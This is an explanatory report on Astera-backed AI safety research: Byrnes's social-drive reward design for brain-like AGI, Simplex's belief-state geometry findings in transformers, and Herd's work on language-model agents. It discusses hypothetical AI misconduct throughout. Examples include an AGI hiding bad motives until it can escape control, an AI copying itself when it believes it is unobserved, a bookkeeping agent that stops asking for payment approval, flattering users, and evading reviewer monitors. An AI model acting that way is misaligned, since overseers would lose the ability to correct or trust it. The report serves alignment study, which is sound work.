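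In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of two sisters, Alice and Beth, whose parents will buy either pizza or sushi. Beth argues for sushi, which makes a disappointing evening more likely for Alice, and Alice's brain moves Beth some way from friend towards enemy. Byrnes hasn't worked out exactly how this happens. A powerful machine that made the same adjustment could turn against anyone who got in its way, which is a good reason to want the friend–enemy setting fixed.

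Sympathy causes problems even without spite. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and people can get relief either by helping or by not thinking about it. They can look away, decide that the sufferer is unimportant or really an enemy, see them as less than a person, or persuade themselves that nothing is wrong. Very strong sympathy has a different danger, because a machine that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might strap them all to tables and give them heroin.

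Byrnes thinks Approval Reward limits what people do out of sympathy. Someone who wants her friends to think well of her, and who has come to take pride in being decent, won't slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, however much she wants him to cheer up. Byrnes wants an AGI to have something similar because he knows no other way to make it honest, respectful of people's wishes and reluctant to break rules.

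### What kind of evidence supports the theory

Byrnes built the theory by fitting known facts about the brain to everyday experience, and he is less confident in its more specific parts. He is most confident in the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly comfortable with the brief empathetic simulations, and much less sure of the circuit that produces compassion and spite. He can only guess where the flag is in the brain, and he doesn't know which cells hold the friend-or-enemy setting, though he suspects they are in the hypothalamus.

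Experiments on rats give the theory some support. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards the trapped rats. That looks like compassion that depends on friendship. But he notes that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would require no empathetic simulation. He found no evidence on whether rats go out of their way to spite rats they dislike.

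Everyday experience is a weak test of Byrnes's theory because the theory can easily be revised to fit it. Byrnes used to think that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone who makes an encounter feel important, which he considers a better match for ordinary life. That change may well be right. The theory also makes riskier predictions, such as that extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose arousal tends to be low, should care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. Byrnes mentioned this prediction in a footnote and said he hadn't checked it.

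Byrnes suggests looking for the flag in the laboratory by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing the cells it sends signals to, and testing them one by one. According to his 2024 review, *My AGI safety research*, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells, most of which nobody has yet measured. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls his own method "armchair hypothesizing" and says it needs data from experiments and from connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring.

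Asterisk praised Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering, which someone could accept while rejecting his account of compassion. His paper on social instincts is still a preprint, and its third version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), appeared in May.

Even complete success in neuroscience would not settle what reward function a brain-like AGI should have, because no such AGI exists to test the drives on. After turning from the brain to alignment in 2025, Byrnes compared his earlier progress to zipping down a street and that year's to wading through waist-deep mud. Progress was slower partly because neuroscience has many existing experiments to draw on, while the alignment of brain-like AGI has almost none.

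### Controlled AGI and Social-instinct AGI

Byrnes has had both types of plan in mind since at least 2022. In his 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, he suggests desires that engineers might plant in a Controlled AGI, such as to be subservient, to follow the law or to invent a better solar cell. The machine would first learn enough about the world to have a concept of, say, following the law. The engineers would then find the activity that represented this concept and make thoughts containing the concept attractive to the machine. The machine would keep learning, and the engineers would hope the desire lasted.

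In 2023, Byrnes set out a simple version in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, where "RL" stands for reinforcement learning. He had no strong reason to think the plan would or wouldn't lead to a good future.

A Social-instinct AGI would develop its own desires. Byrnes (2026) gives the fullest outline of how to build one in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July. The machine would need concepts of human emotions that its reward function could recognise. It might acquire them by having emotions of its own, as people do, but Byrnes leans towards having it watch many videos of people and asking programmers to find and label the concepts it forms. It would also need detectors for faces and voices, so that it paid attention to people. Videos could be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would require live conversation,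 because the machine would need people to judge it. The programmers could choose whose approval it cared about.

Both plans may therefore involve searching a learned model for particular concepts. During 2025, Byrnes came to see them as two points on a spectrum, and he thought every plan on that spectrum was bad.

Byrnes's main objection to Controlled AGI in December 2025 was that a planted desire might not survive continual learning. Suppose engineers give a machine a desire to protect human health, and it later discovers how to copy a person's mind into a computer. Its original concept of health doesn't settle whether the copy is healthy, or whether the person still needs a body. The machine would have to extend the concept, and its makers might be appalled by the result. He was also uneasy because no creature has ever had a motivation system like this, so nobody knows from experience how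 one might go wrong.

Engineers could try to keep the machine's desire as they intended by labelling new situations as good or bad. But eventually the machine would reach situations where the labels no longer matched what the engineers meant, perhaps because it had learned to impress the people doing the labelling. If the engineers stopped adding labels, the machine's understanding would keep changing and the old labels would slowly lose their meaning. Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma. It applies to both types of plan, and he tentatively favours continuing to update, since that is what happens to people.

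Reading the AGI's thoughts would help only up to a point. Its world model might contain millions of entries, some as hard to put into words as a good salesman's skill, and they would keep changing as it learned. A company that paused its AGI to inspect them all could lose to a competitor that didn't. By July 2026, Byrnes was much more pessimistic about Controlled AGI than about Social-instinct AGI.

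Byrnes had worried about social-instinct AGI for a different reason. Human drives might produce decent behaviour only in a creature that thinks at human speed, lives in a human society and has to deal with others of roughly equal power. These conditions might have to last for as long as the AGI ran, and he doubted that anyone could provide them. An AGI might think a hundred times faster than a person and have no reason to fear anyone's disapproval.

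He returned to this in July, in an imaginary argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would discover, so it would never picture being caught. The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither will catch them falling short. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't even mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that what he cares about is being an honest person.

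Byrnes now believes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires them in the right way. Most of the support for this comes from his own introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most people. He has never had unchecked power over anybody, so he can't know from experience how well his honesty would survive it.

### Would such a machine care about creatures unlike itself?

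In 2022 a reader asked Byrnes whether human compassion was the right model. People generally care most about other people, less about apes, even less about the billions of animals they farm, and hardly at all about microbes. If the instinct is to be kinder to others the more they resemble oneself, an AGI that had it would be kind to other AGIs and might care as little about people as people do about microbes.

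Byrnes replied that the instinct probably doesn't depend on resemblance. Dogs can be fond of humans and goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs. He suspected that people love elephants more for their faces and the way they move than for any similarity to people. The brainstem's face detector seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs arranged in an upside-down triangle. In an AGI, engineers could replace it with an ordinary image classifier that responds to whatever they choose. He thought it would be easy to build an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

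This answers the objection as the reader put it, because it lets engineers control what first triggers the machine's concern, but it is less convincing about what happens later. Byrnes wrote in 2026 that people keep revising whom they care about. Someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or making friends with people who worry about bees. People can also stop caring, and they have a motive to do so when sympathy becomes unpleasant. An AGI with Sympathy Reward would have the same motive, and might find it more comfortable to conclude that humans don't really have feelings.

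An AGI could also care about too many things. If it spent the world's resources on the welfare of teddy bears, that would be a serious problem, so Byrnes can't make its compassion as broad as possible. His instinct is to tune it specifically to people and rely on them to want good treatment for animals, which he thinks they mostly do when they don't have to give anything up. Farm animals would then depend on human goodwill, and the reader had already described how little of it they get.

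### The plan he reached in 2026

In the January 2026 revision of his introductory series, Byrnes lists reward function design among eight research programmes he recommends to others. He gives it four stars out of five, or five if the work is aimed closely at alignment. He complains that reinforcement learning researchers have always cared far more about how an agent can maximise its reward than about what the reward should be. They have produced a few useful ideas, such as a reward for curiosity and methods that infer a goal from someone's behaviour, and he would like to see dozens more.

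In his own attempt, in the July notes, Byrnes assumes that one team already has a powerful brain-like AGI that lies and cheats to get its reward. Other teams will have their own within about two years, perhaps within months. The machines need so little computing power that governments can't easily keep track of them. The first team asks Byrnes what reward function to use. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, but he looks for the least hopeless advice.

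Byrnes's advice on what motives to give an AGI has to meet several demands. Somebody must know how to instill those motives, and the people in charge must be willing to follow the plan. The AGI must also quickly help protect the world from the ruthless AGI that another team may be about to build. Byrnes rejects any plan that fails this last demand, even one that safely cures cancer, because the next team could still destroy everything.

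Byrnes rejects the idea of an obedient assistant. If it wanted its users' immediate approval it would flatter them, and if it wanted their eventual approval it might brainwash them. A machine that solved one narrow engineering problem would be safer, but he can't think of a narrow problem whose solution would stop the other teams. A machine that set out to protect the world by itself could probably do it, but it would almost certainly escape human control, and everyone's future would then depend on whether its makers had got its values right.

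Byrnes's current favourite plan is what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change anything. It would try to work out what people should do about superintelligence and tell them, whether or not they wanted to hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others he can think of seem worse. The AGI could be wrong, or it could be right and still fail to persuade anyone, as many disagreeable nerds have before.

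The plan depends on the machine being honest, and Byrnes thinks pride could make it so. He describes two ways people come to take pride in something. A girl might become proud of her knowledge of birds because the older children she admires are birdwatchers. Or she might love birds from the start, come to admire anyone who knows about them, and then become proud of being that kind of person herself.

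An AGI that learned honesty by seeking the approval of people it admired might learn only to seem honest, because that is easier. Byrnes prefers to start by giving the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding things. It would then come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. He admits that this approach sounds crazy and convoluted, and that he may like it partly because he believes he became scrupulous about honesty the same way.

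The different rewards would also need the right strengths. Byrnes argues that extremely strong Sympathy Reward would produce the machine with the heroin drips and extremely weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, so there should be a range in between where it does some good without overriding everything else. He grants that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows where the range is. Every setting strong enough to matter may also do some harm.

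One reader of the notes suggested giving up on social drives and making an AI strongly averse to risk, an idea that William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have developed. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied with an example in which a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the AI gets nothing, and another team's rogue machine then destroys it. The AI could instead give people honest advice about how to stop the rogue machine, but this carries the same danger because they may ignore it. Unless they are more than 50 per cent likely to follow the advice, the AI does better by rebelling.

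The AI would earn a guaranteed $500 by giving bad advice that people like, even though the rogue machine would destroy it afterwards. An AI cautious enough to prefer a guaranteed $500 to rebellion might also prefer flattering its users to telling them the truth. The reader answered that the method is cheap enough for every developer to adopt, so there might be no rogue machine to stop. Universal adoption would require the kind of agreement among developers that Byrnes assumes has already failed.

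Byrnes next wants to study why people turn out so differently. Genes strongly influence adult personality, and he suspects they do so partly by changing the strength of innate drives. If he could work out which drives make one person care about the truth and another tell people what they want to hear, he would have many examples of how innate drives lead to adult traits, where he now has one. He had once thought of this as a project to do for fun. His posts for the rest of that summer covered other subjects, including how language models learn and how they go wrong.

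## Simplex and Seth Herd: Astera's safety research on today's AI models

Byrnes is trying to choose motives for a kind of AI that nobody has built. Astera's other safety researchers study the kind that people already use. The Simplex team studies what neural networks that predict text learn about the world. Herd studies how engineers will turn such networks into agents that act alone for long periods, and whether those agents will keep doing what people want.

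In *Understanding intelligence*, Mahalingam (2025) asked Shai and Riechers why they had left academia. Shai had been training rats and recording their brain activity, and he thought he had a fair idea of how intelligence works. Then ChatGPT came out, and he found he could explain almost nothing about its abilities from its design. Riechers had studied the limits of predicting a chaotic world from very little information. Their theory comes from that work in computational mechanics, a branch of physics.

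### A hidden process and an ideal observer

Suppose an office canteen follows a three-day cycle. It serves soup on the first day and pasta on the second, and on the third the cook tosses a coin to choose between them. A new employee knows the rule but doesn't know which day of the cycle it is. The day of the cycle is a hidden state, and the lunch is the symbol she sees. Mathematicians call such a process a hidden Markov model. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same cycle with zeros and ones instead of soup and pasta.

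On her first morning she gives each kind of day a probability of one third. Lunch is pasta, so it can't be a soup day. A pasta day was certain to produce pasta and a coin day had only a 50% chance, so she now thinks a pasta day is twice as likely as a coin day. Overnight the cycle moves on one step. The next lunch is soup, and she updates her probabilities the same way.

| | Soup day | Pasta day | Coin day |
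|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first lunch | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Multiplied by the chance of pasta (0, 1, 1/2) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Divided by the total, 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Moved on to the second day | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Multiplied by the chance of soup (1, 0, 1/2) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Divided by the total, 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Moved on to the third day | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Shai and colleagues write each full update as one formula:

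η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of probabilities before the symbol x appears, and η′ is the row afterwards. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the chance of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The employee starts at the centre. After the pasta, she is on the edge between the soup and coin corners, and after the soup, she is halfway between the soup and pasta corners. With four hidden states, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the general name for these shapes is a simplex. The team calls each point a belief state, though "belief" here means only a set of probabilities. The belief-state geometry is the pattern formed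 by all the points an observer can reach.

A colleague who had eaten soup first and then pasta would know that the third day was a coin day. Both women would give soup 50:50 odds at the next lunch, but they would disagree about the lunch after that. The colleague would be sure of soup, while the new employee would think pasta three times as likely as soup. Anyone who remembered only the odds for the next lunch would lose information needed to predict the following one.

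### The 2024 experiment

Shai and colleagues predicted that a network trained only to guess the next symbol would track belief states. They trained a small four-layer transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each state usually emits its own letter but sometimes emits another, so even an ideal observer is never quite certain of the current state. The observer's possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

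After each letter, the transformer holds 64 numbers in what engineers call its residual stream, the running record that each layer reads and adds to. The team recorded these numbers for every possible input and worked out what an ideal observer would believe at the same moment. Then it looked for one fixed rule that would turn the first into the second:

b ≈ Wa + c

In this rule, a is the list of 64 numbers, b is the three probabilities, and W and c are constants that the team fitted by ordinary linear regression. It can only stretch, rotate, flatten and shift the data, so it couldn't do the Bayesian arithmetic itself.

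The regression recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the team shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched their inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

The network trained on Mess3 could have been representing only the odds for the next letter, because in that process those odds already reveal the whole belief. The team therefore trained another network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal points closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-bit odds much less closely (R² of 0.31).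 The belief geometry was spread over several layers, and the team could recover it only by combining them.

These were tiny systems, with at most five hidden states and three symbols, and the team had not tested whether the networks used the beliefs they contained. Astera became involved with the idea after this early success. Shai had begun the work on a Lightspeed Grant and continued it at the research programme PIBBSS, according to the forum post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, which preceded the paper of the same name.

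### Attention, mixed sources and separate maps

The canteen employee updates her belief one lunch at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what an observer would believe under the same restriction. In the canteen, the employee would have to score each past lunch separately and add up the scores, without considering the order of the whole menu. This gives a cruder belief with a different geometry. In its July progress report that year, Simplex (2025) reported finding this cruder geometry after the first attention layer, though the match wasn't perfect. The next part of the network turned it into something closer to the geometry of the full belief.

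The same report explains how a network adapts to a prompt when its training data came from several sources. In one experiment, the sources were 29 coins with different biases. If the prompt is a series of flips of the fair coin and the first is heads, the network should shift towards the coins that favour heads, so its predictions should get worse before they get better. The experiment showed this pattern, and the effect was stronger in networks trained on more coins. Simplex thinks language models use a similar process to identify whether they are reading Wikipedia, Reddit or computer code, and perhaps what kind of person is writing.

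A real language model has to track many things at once, and a single map of all their combinations soon becomes very large. If the canteen's cycle and the local weather each had three hidden states, a joint map would need 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 dimensions, while two separate maps would need two each, or 4 in total. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which kind a network learns. They ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single stream of 432 possible symbols, with nothing to indicate that it came from five processes. A joint map would have needed 242 dimensions and separate maps 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations.

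Larger networks with plenty of room did much the same. The team then added noise that tied the five processes together, so separate maps would lose useful information. The networks still learned something close to separate maps first, and expanded them only later. If large models do this too, researchers might be able to study one small part of a model's knowledge without deciphering all of it.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to processes that respond to each other, as people in a conversation do. Two of its four authors had also worked on the Simplex paper. The small transformers in the study kept a separate map for each agent. When the researchers replaced a network's belief about one agent with a different belief, its predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to the values expected from the theory, although some other processes were harder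 to steer.

### How far the method reaches into large language models

All of those networks had learned from artificial symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a step towards ordinary language. A small model trained on natural-looking text kept a noisy version of the ideal observer's belief about an eight-state variable planted in the text.

The furthest advance so far is *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, a September study by Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), including Shai and Riechers. They took six open-weight language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters, and without further training gave each a prompt of 20,000 letters (such as "F Q V F Q") generated by a hidden process. Thirty of the 40 processes were new, so the models had probably never encountered most of them. The team could read the correct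 belief from the models' activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

The team also found that overwriting the belief in the last third of a model's layers shifted the next prediction to fit the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. Astera funded this work with several others, including Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute.

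The high R² values warrant some caution. For most of the process families, the team got surprisingly good fits even from sequences with little or no memory, which have hardly any hidden state to track. The team also chose processes that the models could predict well. Because a belief includes the odds for the next letter, those odds alone might explain the shift in predictions.

Beliefs are much harder to find in ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson tried this with support from Simplex in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). He used a tool that splits the activity of Google's Gemma-2-9B into thousands of simpler features, grouped them, and looked for groups that formed triangles or tetrahedra. He then checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Of the 13 promising groups,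 5 passed at least one version of this test, and none of the 3 random groups did.

One of the five seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. But Levinson's AI grader couldn't reliably recognise one of its three corners, and when he used the various groups to steer the model, most did no better than the random ones. He calls the findings preliminary. Sarfati and seven co-authors also raise a question about the linear rule itself in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which concludes that purely linear accounts of concepts in language models are often inadequate.

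Simplex can therefore read a large model's beliefs about a hidden process when Simplex has chosen the process, but it can't yet list what a model has inferred about a user from a conversation.

### Is understanding intelligence itself safety?

In its advertisement for a Simplex researcher, Astera states the team's position as "understanding is safety". Riechers was more specific, telling Mahalingam that AI systems sometimes explain themselves in ways that don't match their real reasoning, and that people largely can't tell what the systems intend without looking inside them.

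A reliable monitor built on this theory could detect some of that. Suppose a company tests an AI that handles customers' refunds. The monitor might show that the AI assigned a 90 per cent probability to being in a test, even though it said it was serving a real customer. The company would learn that the AI had said something it believed to be false, and that its good behaviour in the test was poor evidence of how it would treat real customers.

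But the monitor wouldn't show what the AI would do with a real customer. Two systems could assign the same high probability to being unobserved, and one might finish the job while the other copied itself to another computer. The difference would come from their goals, which belief-state geometry doesn't cover because it is a theory of how a system predicts. In Byrnes's terms, it describes something the Learning Subsystem has learned, but not the drives that determine how that learning is used.

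A model's beliefs could indirectly reveal its goals. A language model that has only learned to predict text writes in the voice of whatever character the text suggests, so if it gave a high probability to that character being a swindler, researchers could infer a good deal about its next paragraph. An agent that plans may also predict its own future actions, and a monitor might find a bad plan in those predictions before the agent carried it out. Nobody has demonstrated this with Simplex's methods. Developers also train today's models with rewards after the prediction stage, and Astera's advertisement lists reinforcement learning among the areas the theory still has to cover.

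Building a monitor of this kind would also require knowing what to look for. In Simplex's successful experiments, the researchers had the right answers and used them to fit the rule, but no one has a set of examples correctly labelled "this AI intends to escape". In an early funding proposal, Simplex named other ways the approach could fail. The theory describes ideal prediction, and real systems fall short. Important behaviour might depend on details of a network's design that the theory leaves out, or the methods might not work on the largest models. The team now has a group whose job is to find where its framework fails.

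The proposal also includes a more modest use that could help sooner, which is to test other researchers' interpretability tools. Simplex knows the correct geometry of its artificial processes, so it can check whether a tool finds it. If a tool misses a triangle in a toy network, its results on a large network probably shouldn't reassure anyone.

Astera also supports the work by arguing that a science of intelligence might show that one brain-like approach is much riskier than another, and so lead developers to choose the safer one. Simplex's experiments haven't yet compared approaches in this way. The team hopes to test its mathematics on brain data, which would bring it closer to such a comparison.

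Some of Simplex's results could also be useful to people who build AI. An engineer who knew why networks prefer separate maps might design one that learned them faster. Simplex also wants to explain how networks cope with situations outside their training, which every AI company would like to know. George's team studies how an AI learns a world model, which is very close to Simplex's subject, and an advance there would make an AI more capable whether or not it helped anyone monitor it.

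### Seth Herd's move from brains to language models

Herd spent his years in O'Reilly's laboratory studying how a brain whose neurons all work at once can produce one thought after another, a question that later became important in AI. He started with visual attention, the subject of his doctoral thesis, and went on to planning and decisions. Part of his answer, which he did not publish at the time, is that the neurons behind a thought tire and a related thought takes over. When the choice of next thought matters, the brain selects it with a system much like the one that selects movements.

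Language models now reason similarly, writing out one step after another. Herd had believed since about 2004 that brain-like AGI was possible in his lifetime, but he now thinks language models have overtaken that approach. He gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the first AI able to take over the world will be an extended language model. He still thinks something like Byrnes's brain-like AGI could plausibly overtake language models.

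Herd compares a language model to the brain's language areas. The model contains a great deal of knowledge but lacks much of what the rest of the brain supplies: a lasting memory of its own experience, a sense of when it might be wrong, and the self-control to follow a plan for weeks. He tries to predict how developers will add these and how each addition could change an AI's goals. In 2023 he expected quick progress from programs like AutoGPT, which repeatedly prompted a language model to pursue a goal. He admits he was largely wrong about how fast and in what order the advances would come, though he was right that step-by-step reasoning would become a major focus. Coding agents have since begun to keep notes and to-do lists.

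Memory worries him most, because a system that keeps learning can drift away from the goals its makers gave it. For example, a firm might tell an AI bookkeeper to ask before making any large payment. After the manager approves 200 requests in a row, the AI writes a note that approval is a formality, and later it reads the note and stops asking. The developers would have tested the AI before it wrote that note. Byrnes has the same worry about desires planted in a brain-like AGI.

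Herd proposes having a separate copy of the model review each plan, and stop it if necessary, before the agent acts on it or stores it in memory. Such checks also prevent expensive mistakes, so companies have a commercial reason to build them. Herd regards the automatic modes of some coding tools as a minimal version. He concedes that a very intelligent model could probably evade its reviewer, but he sees the method as one of several safeguards that might keep a slightly superhuman AI behaving as intended while it helps with alignment research.

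### Instruction-following as a goal

Herd has written most about giving an AGI the goals of following instructions, working out what people mean, and checking with them before it acts. The alternative is an AGI with good values of its own, which eventually wouldn't need to ask. Suppose a mayor wants an AGI to clean up a river. An AGI acting on its own values might shut a factory upstream, while one that follows instructions would say that closing it was the quickest way, describe the effects on the town, and wait for an answer.

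His main reason is that people can then use the AGI to find their mistakes. They can tell it to be as honest and helpful as possible and ask it about the risks of an order before they give it. Later instructions take priority over earlier ones, so people can correct a poor first attempt. With an AGI that acts on its own values, the developers might have to get those values right the first time. Herd weakly believes that following instructions is the easier goal overall.

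He also admits that it has an enormous drawback, because an obedient AGI is only as good as the person instructing it. If many governments and companies each had one, they could use them to invent new weapons and threaten each other, which Herd fears could be almost as dangerous as an AGI with bad goals. He has therefore moved a good way back towards hoping for AGI with values of its own, which would keep that power away from dangerous individuals, and he no longer has a settled favourite.

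Herd's first priority in his 2026 agenda, which he is still pursuing with Astera's support, is to work out more clearly what an aligned AGI built from a language model would look like. He also plans to study how wishful thinking affects alignment researchers. Relatedly, he worries that AI systems will help write alignment plans that are convincing but wrong, so he wants them to get better at noticing their own errors, though he accepts that this would also make them more capable. Most of his work consists of arguments and forecasts, so the main test of it is what AI companies build.

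### How these bets compare with research on reward functions

Byrnes's research will matter most if somebody builds a brain-like AGI and looks for a reward function for it, while Herd's will matter most if language-model agents become dangerous first. The second looks more likely at present, since such agents already exist and are acquiring the memory and planning he wrote about. Astera has supported both lines of research, though its own developers are pursuing brain-like AI.

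Simplex could be useful in either case, because both of Byrnes's plans may depend on finding a concept such as honesty inside an AGI's learned model, and Simplex is developing methods for that kind of search. That search would be far harder than any the team has done, since Balcells and colleagues looked only for a few hidden states they had defined in advance.

Simplex has a large advantage in evidence because its researchers can make precise predictions about existing networks and run experiments that could prove them wrong. Herd and Byrnes can't yet test their main ideas this way. But Simplex gained this precision by studying what networks predict, and Byrnes and Herd have done most of Astera's work on what an AGI should want.

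## Should alignment be solved before the brain's learning algorithm is understood?

Byrnes believes researchers should work out what an AGI ought to want before working out how to make one intelligent. He argued this in a July 2024 open reply to Dileep George, who was then at Google DeepMind and trying to discover how the cortex learns. Byrnes urged George to work on AGI motivation first and offered to collaborate. In February 2026 George took charge of AGI research at Astera, where Byrnes also works, but from the outside they still appear to disagree about which problem should come first.

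Safety researchers use the term differential development for ordering research so that safety knowledge arrives before the dangerous capability. Byrnes said he would be happy for George to go back to studying the cortex once someone had solved alignment. Their dispute is about what scientists should choose to study rather than what the law should allow, since neither man was keen on government regulation of large training runs.

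### One learning procedure for the whole cortex

George and Byrnes think the cortex mostly contains the same machinery many times over, even though it handles sight, movement, language and reasoning. On this view, a patch that gets its signals from the eyes learns about edges and faces, and a similar patch that gets its signals from the ears learns about syllables. Both use the same procedure, called the common cortical algorithm.

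Regions of the cortex differ anatomically. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of a single learning algorithm, such as how fast it learns or how its parts connect. The visual areas of people blind from birth often become active when they read Braille, which suggests that the function of a patch of cortex depends heavily on its inputs. But a few related learning algorithms could be just as flexible, so this doesn't prove that the cortex uses only one.

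If the brain has only one learning algorithm, someone who understood how one patch of it learns would have much of the method for learning everything else. Byrnes describes this discovery as George's life goal, and his own as preparing for the possibility that George succeeds. When people assume, as they often do, that Byrnes likes brain-like AGI because he works on its safety, he answers that people who work on earthquake safety don't like earthquakes.

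### Byrnes's argument

The reply to George comes down to six premises:

1. A future AGI will learn by something like the common cortical algorithm, and it won't be a language model.
2. It will have motivations, because people will want it to do things that take planning and persistence.
3. Good motivations won't appear by themselves, and nobody knows how to write code that produces them.
4. Working out the cortex won't supply that code, because the brain's innate drives are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.
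5. Once the cortical algorithm works, people will run AGIs whether or not they are safe, and there may be little time to put things right.
6. Scientists already know enough about the brain to make progress on motivation.

Byrnes concludes that they should solve alignment before they finish working out the cortex.

George agrees about the algorithm. Byrnes couldn't recall George ever discussing what an AGI would want, so he had to guess most of George's other views. He responded to seven positions that George might hold, and there is no public sign that George has said which, if any, he holds.

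George might leave motivation out, as Hawkins sometimes seems to suggest. Byrnes replies that a machine without motivation wouldn't learn well. People get good at mathematics partly because they keep thinking about it, and when they notice they are confused, they investigate only if they want to know the answer. Designers would therefore have to add at least a drive like curiosity. But a curious machine might foresee that people won't give it enough interesting things to do, and it would then have a reason to gain control of its own situation, perhaps by charming them.

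George might also expect good motives to come from the cortex. He often uses Hawkins's terms "old brain" and "new brain" (the neocortex). Hawkins describes the old brain as an ignorant brute that makes people want wealth and dominance, and the new brain as the part that imagines a better future. If Hawkins is right, a machine with only a new brain should be nicer than people.

Byrnes thinks this confuses how a desire feels with where it comes from. A woman on hunger strike may feel that her hunger intrudes from outside and that her wish for freedom is her true self. He argues that both come from innate drives, because otherwise nothing would explain why she cares about freedom and not, for example, about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. He also cites research that found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control caring for the young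 and seeking company after a long isolation.

The rodent research is good evidence that the old brain isn't just a brute, but weaker evidence for Byrnes's further claim that research on the cortex will basically not help with alignment. Both of his plans, Controlled AGI and Social-instinct AGI, may require engineers to find a concept such as honesty inside a machine's learned model. This would presumably be easier if they knew how such a model stores its concepts, which is part of what George is trying to learn. Byrnes can still argue that this knowledge isn't what researchers lack most, and that gaining it early is dangerous.

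### Could people notice problems and adapt?

In *Dileep George* (2024), a May interview on The Trajectory podcast subtitled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor", George said that he was building AI to serve humanity. He granted that people could build AI that made humans obsolete, but he saw no reason to and didn't want to. He expected AI to develop gradually, so that people would notice the problems it caused and adapt.

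There is some historical support for this view. In his talk at Astera, Nielsen mentions that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, because crashes are obvious and cost the industry a lot of money. He also mentions Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that quickly learned racial slurs from its users. Nielsen thinks the embarrassment helped push later companies to develop ways of keeping chatbots polite. He adds that markets did much worse with asbestos, because the harm took a long time to show, and with air pollution, because the harm fell on other people.

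Byrnes argues that hardly anyone will pay attention to a brain-like algorithm as long as it performs worse than language models. He expects that by the time it is clearly better and causing obvious problems, researchers will have finished nearly all the work of developing it. He guesses that an AGI could then become capable of permanently escaping human control within a couple of years, and possibly immediately.

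Some of his reasons concern speed. A machine could read and watch videos perhaps 10 or 100 times faster than a person, and several copies could each talk to someone different and then pool what they had learned. He therefore thinks an AGI would need months of training rather than years to reach the competence of an adult. The chips, software and engineers would already be in place, because companies have assembled them for today's AI. He even guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AGI. George often says his algorithms will need much less data than language models, which makes this guess more plausible, though a program that needs less data doesn't always need less computing power.

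His best reason is that a capable machine might hide the danger it poses. Coup plotters usually wait until they expect to win, rather than making a series of gradually stronger attempts. An AGI with bad motives would likewise have a reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to succeed, so the danger could grow without any increase in visible problems.

This assumes that the machine is already good at hiding its motives when it first acquires bad ones. Weaker machines might plot badly and get caught, which would give George the warning he expects. Byrnes accepts this could happen but doubts people would learn the right lesson. They might patch the particular fault and then decide that AGI causes only small problems. Pundits made a similar mistake in early 2020, when they compared the number of Covid deaths so far with deaths from flu, even though Covid deaths were clearly growing exponentially.

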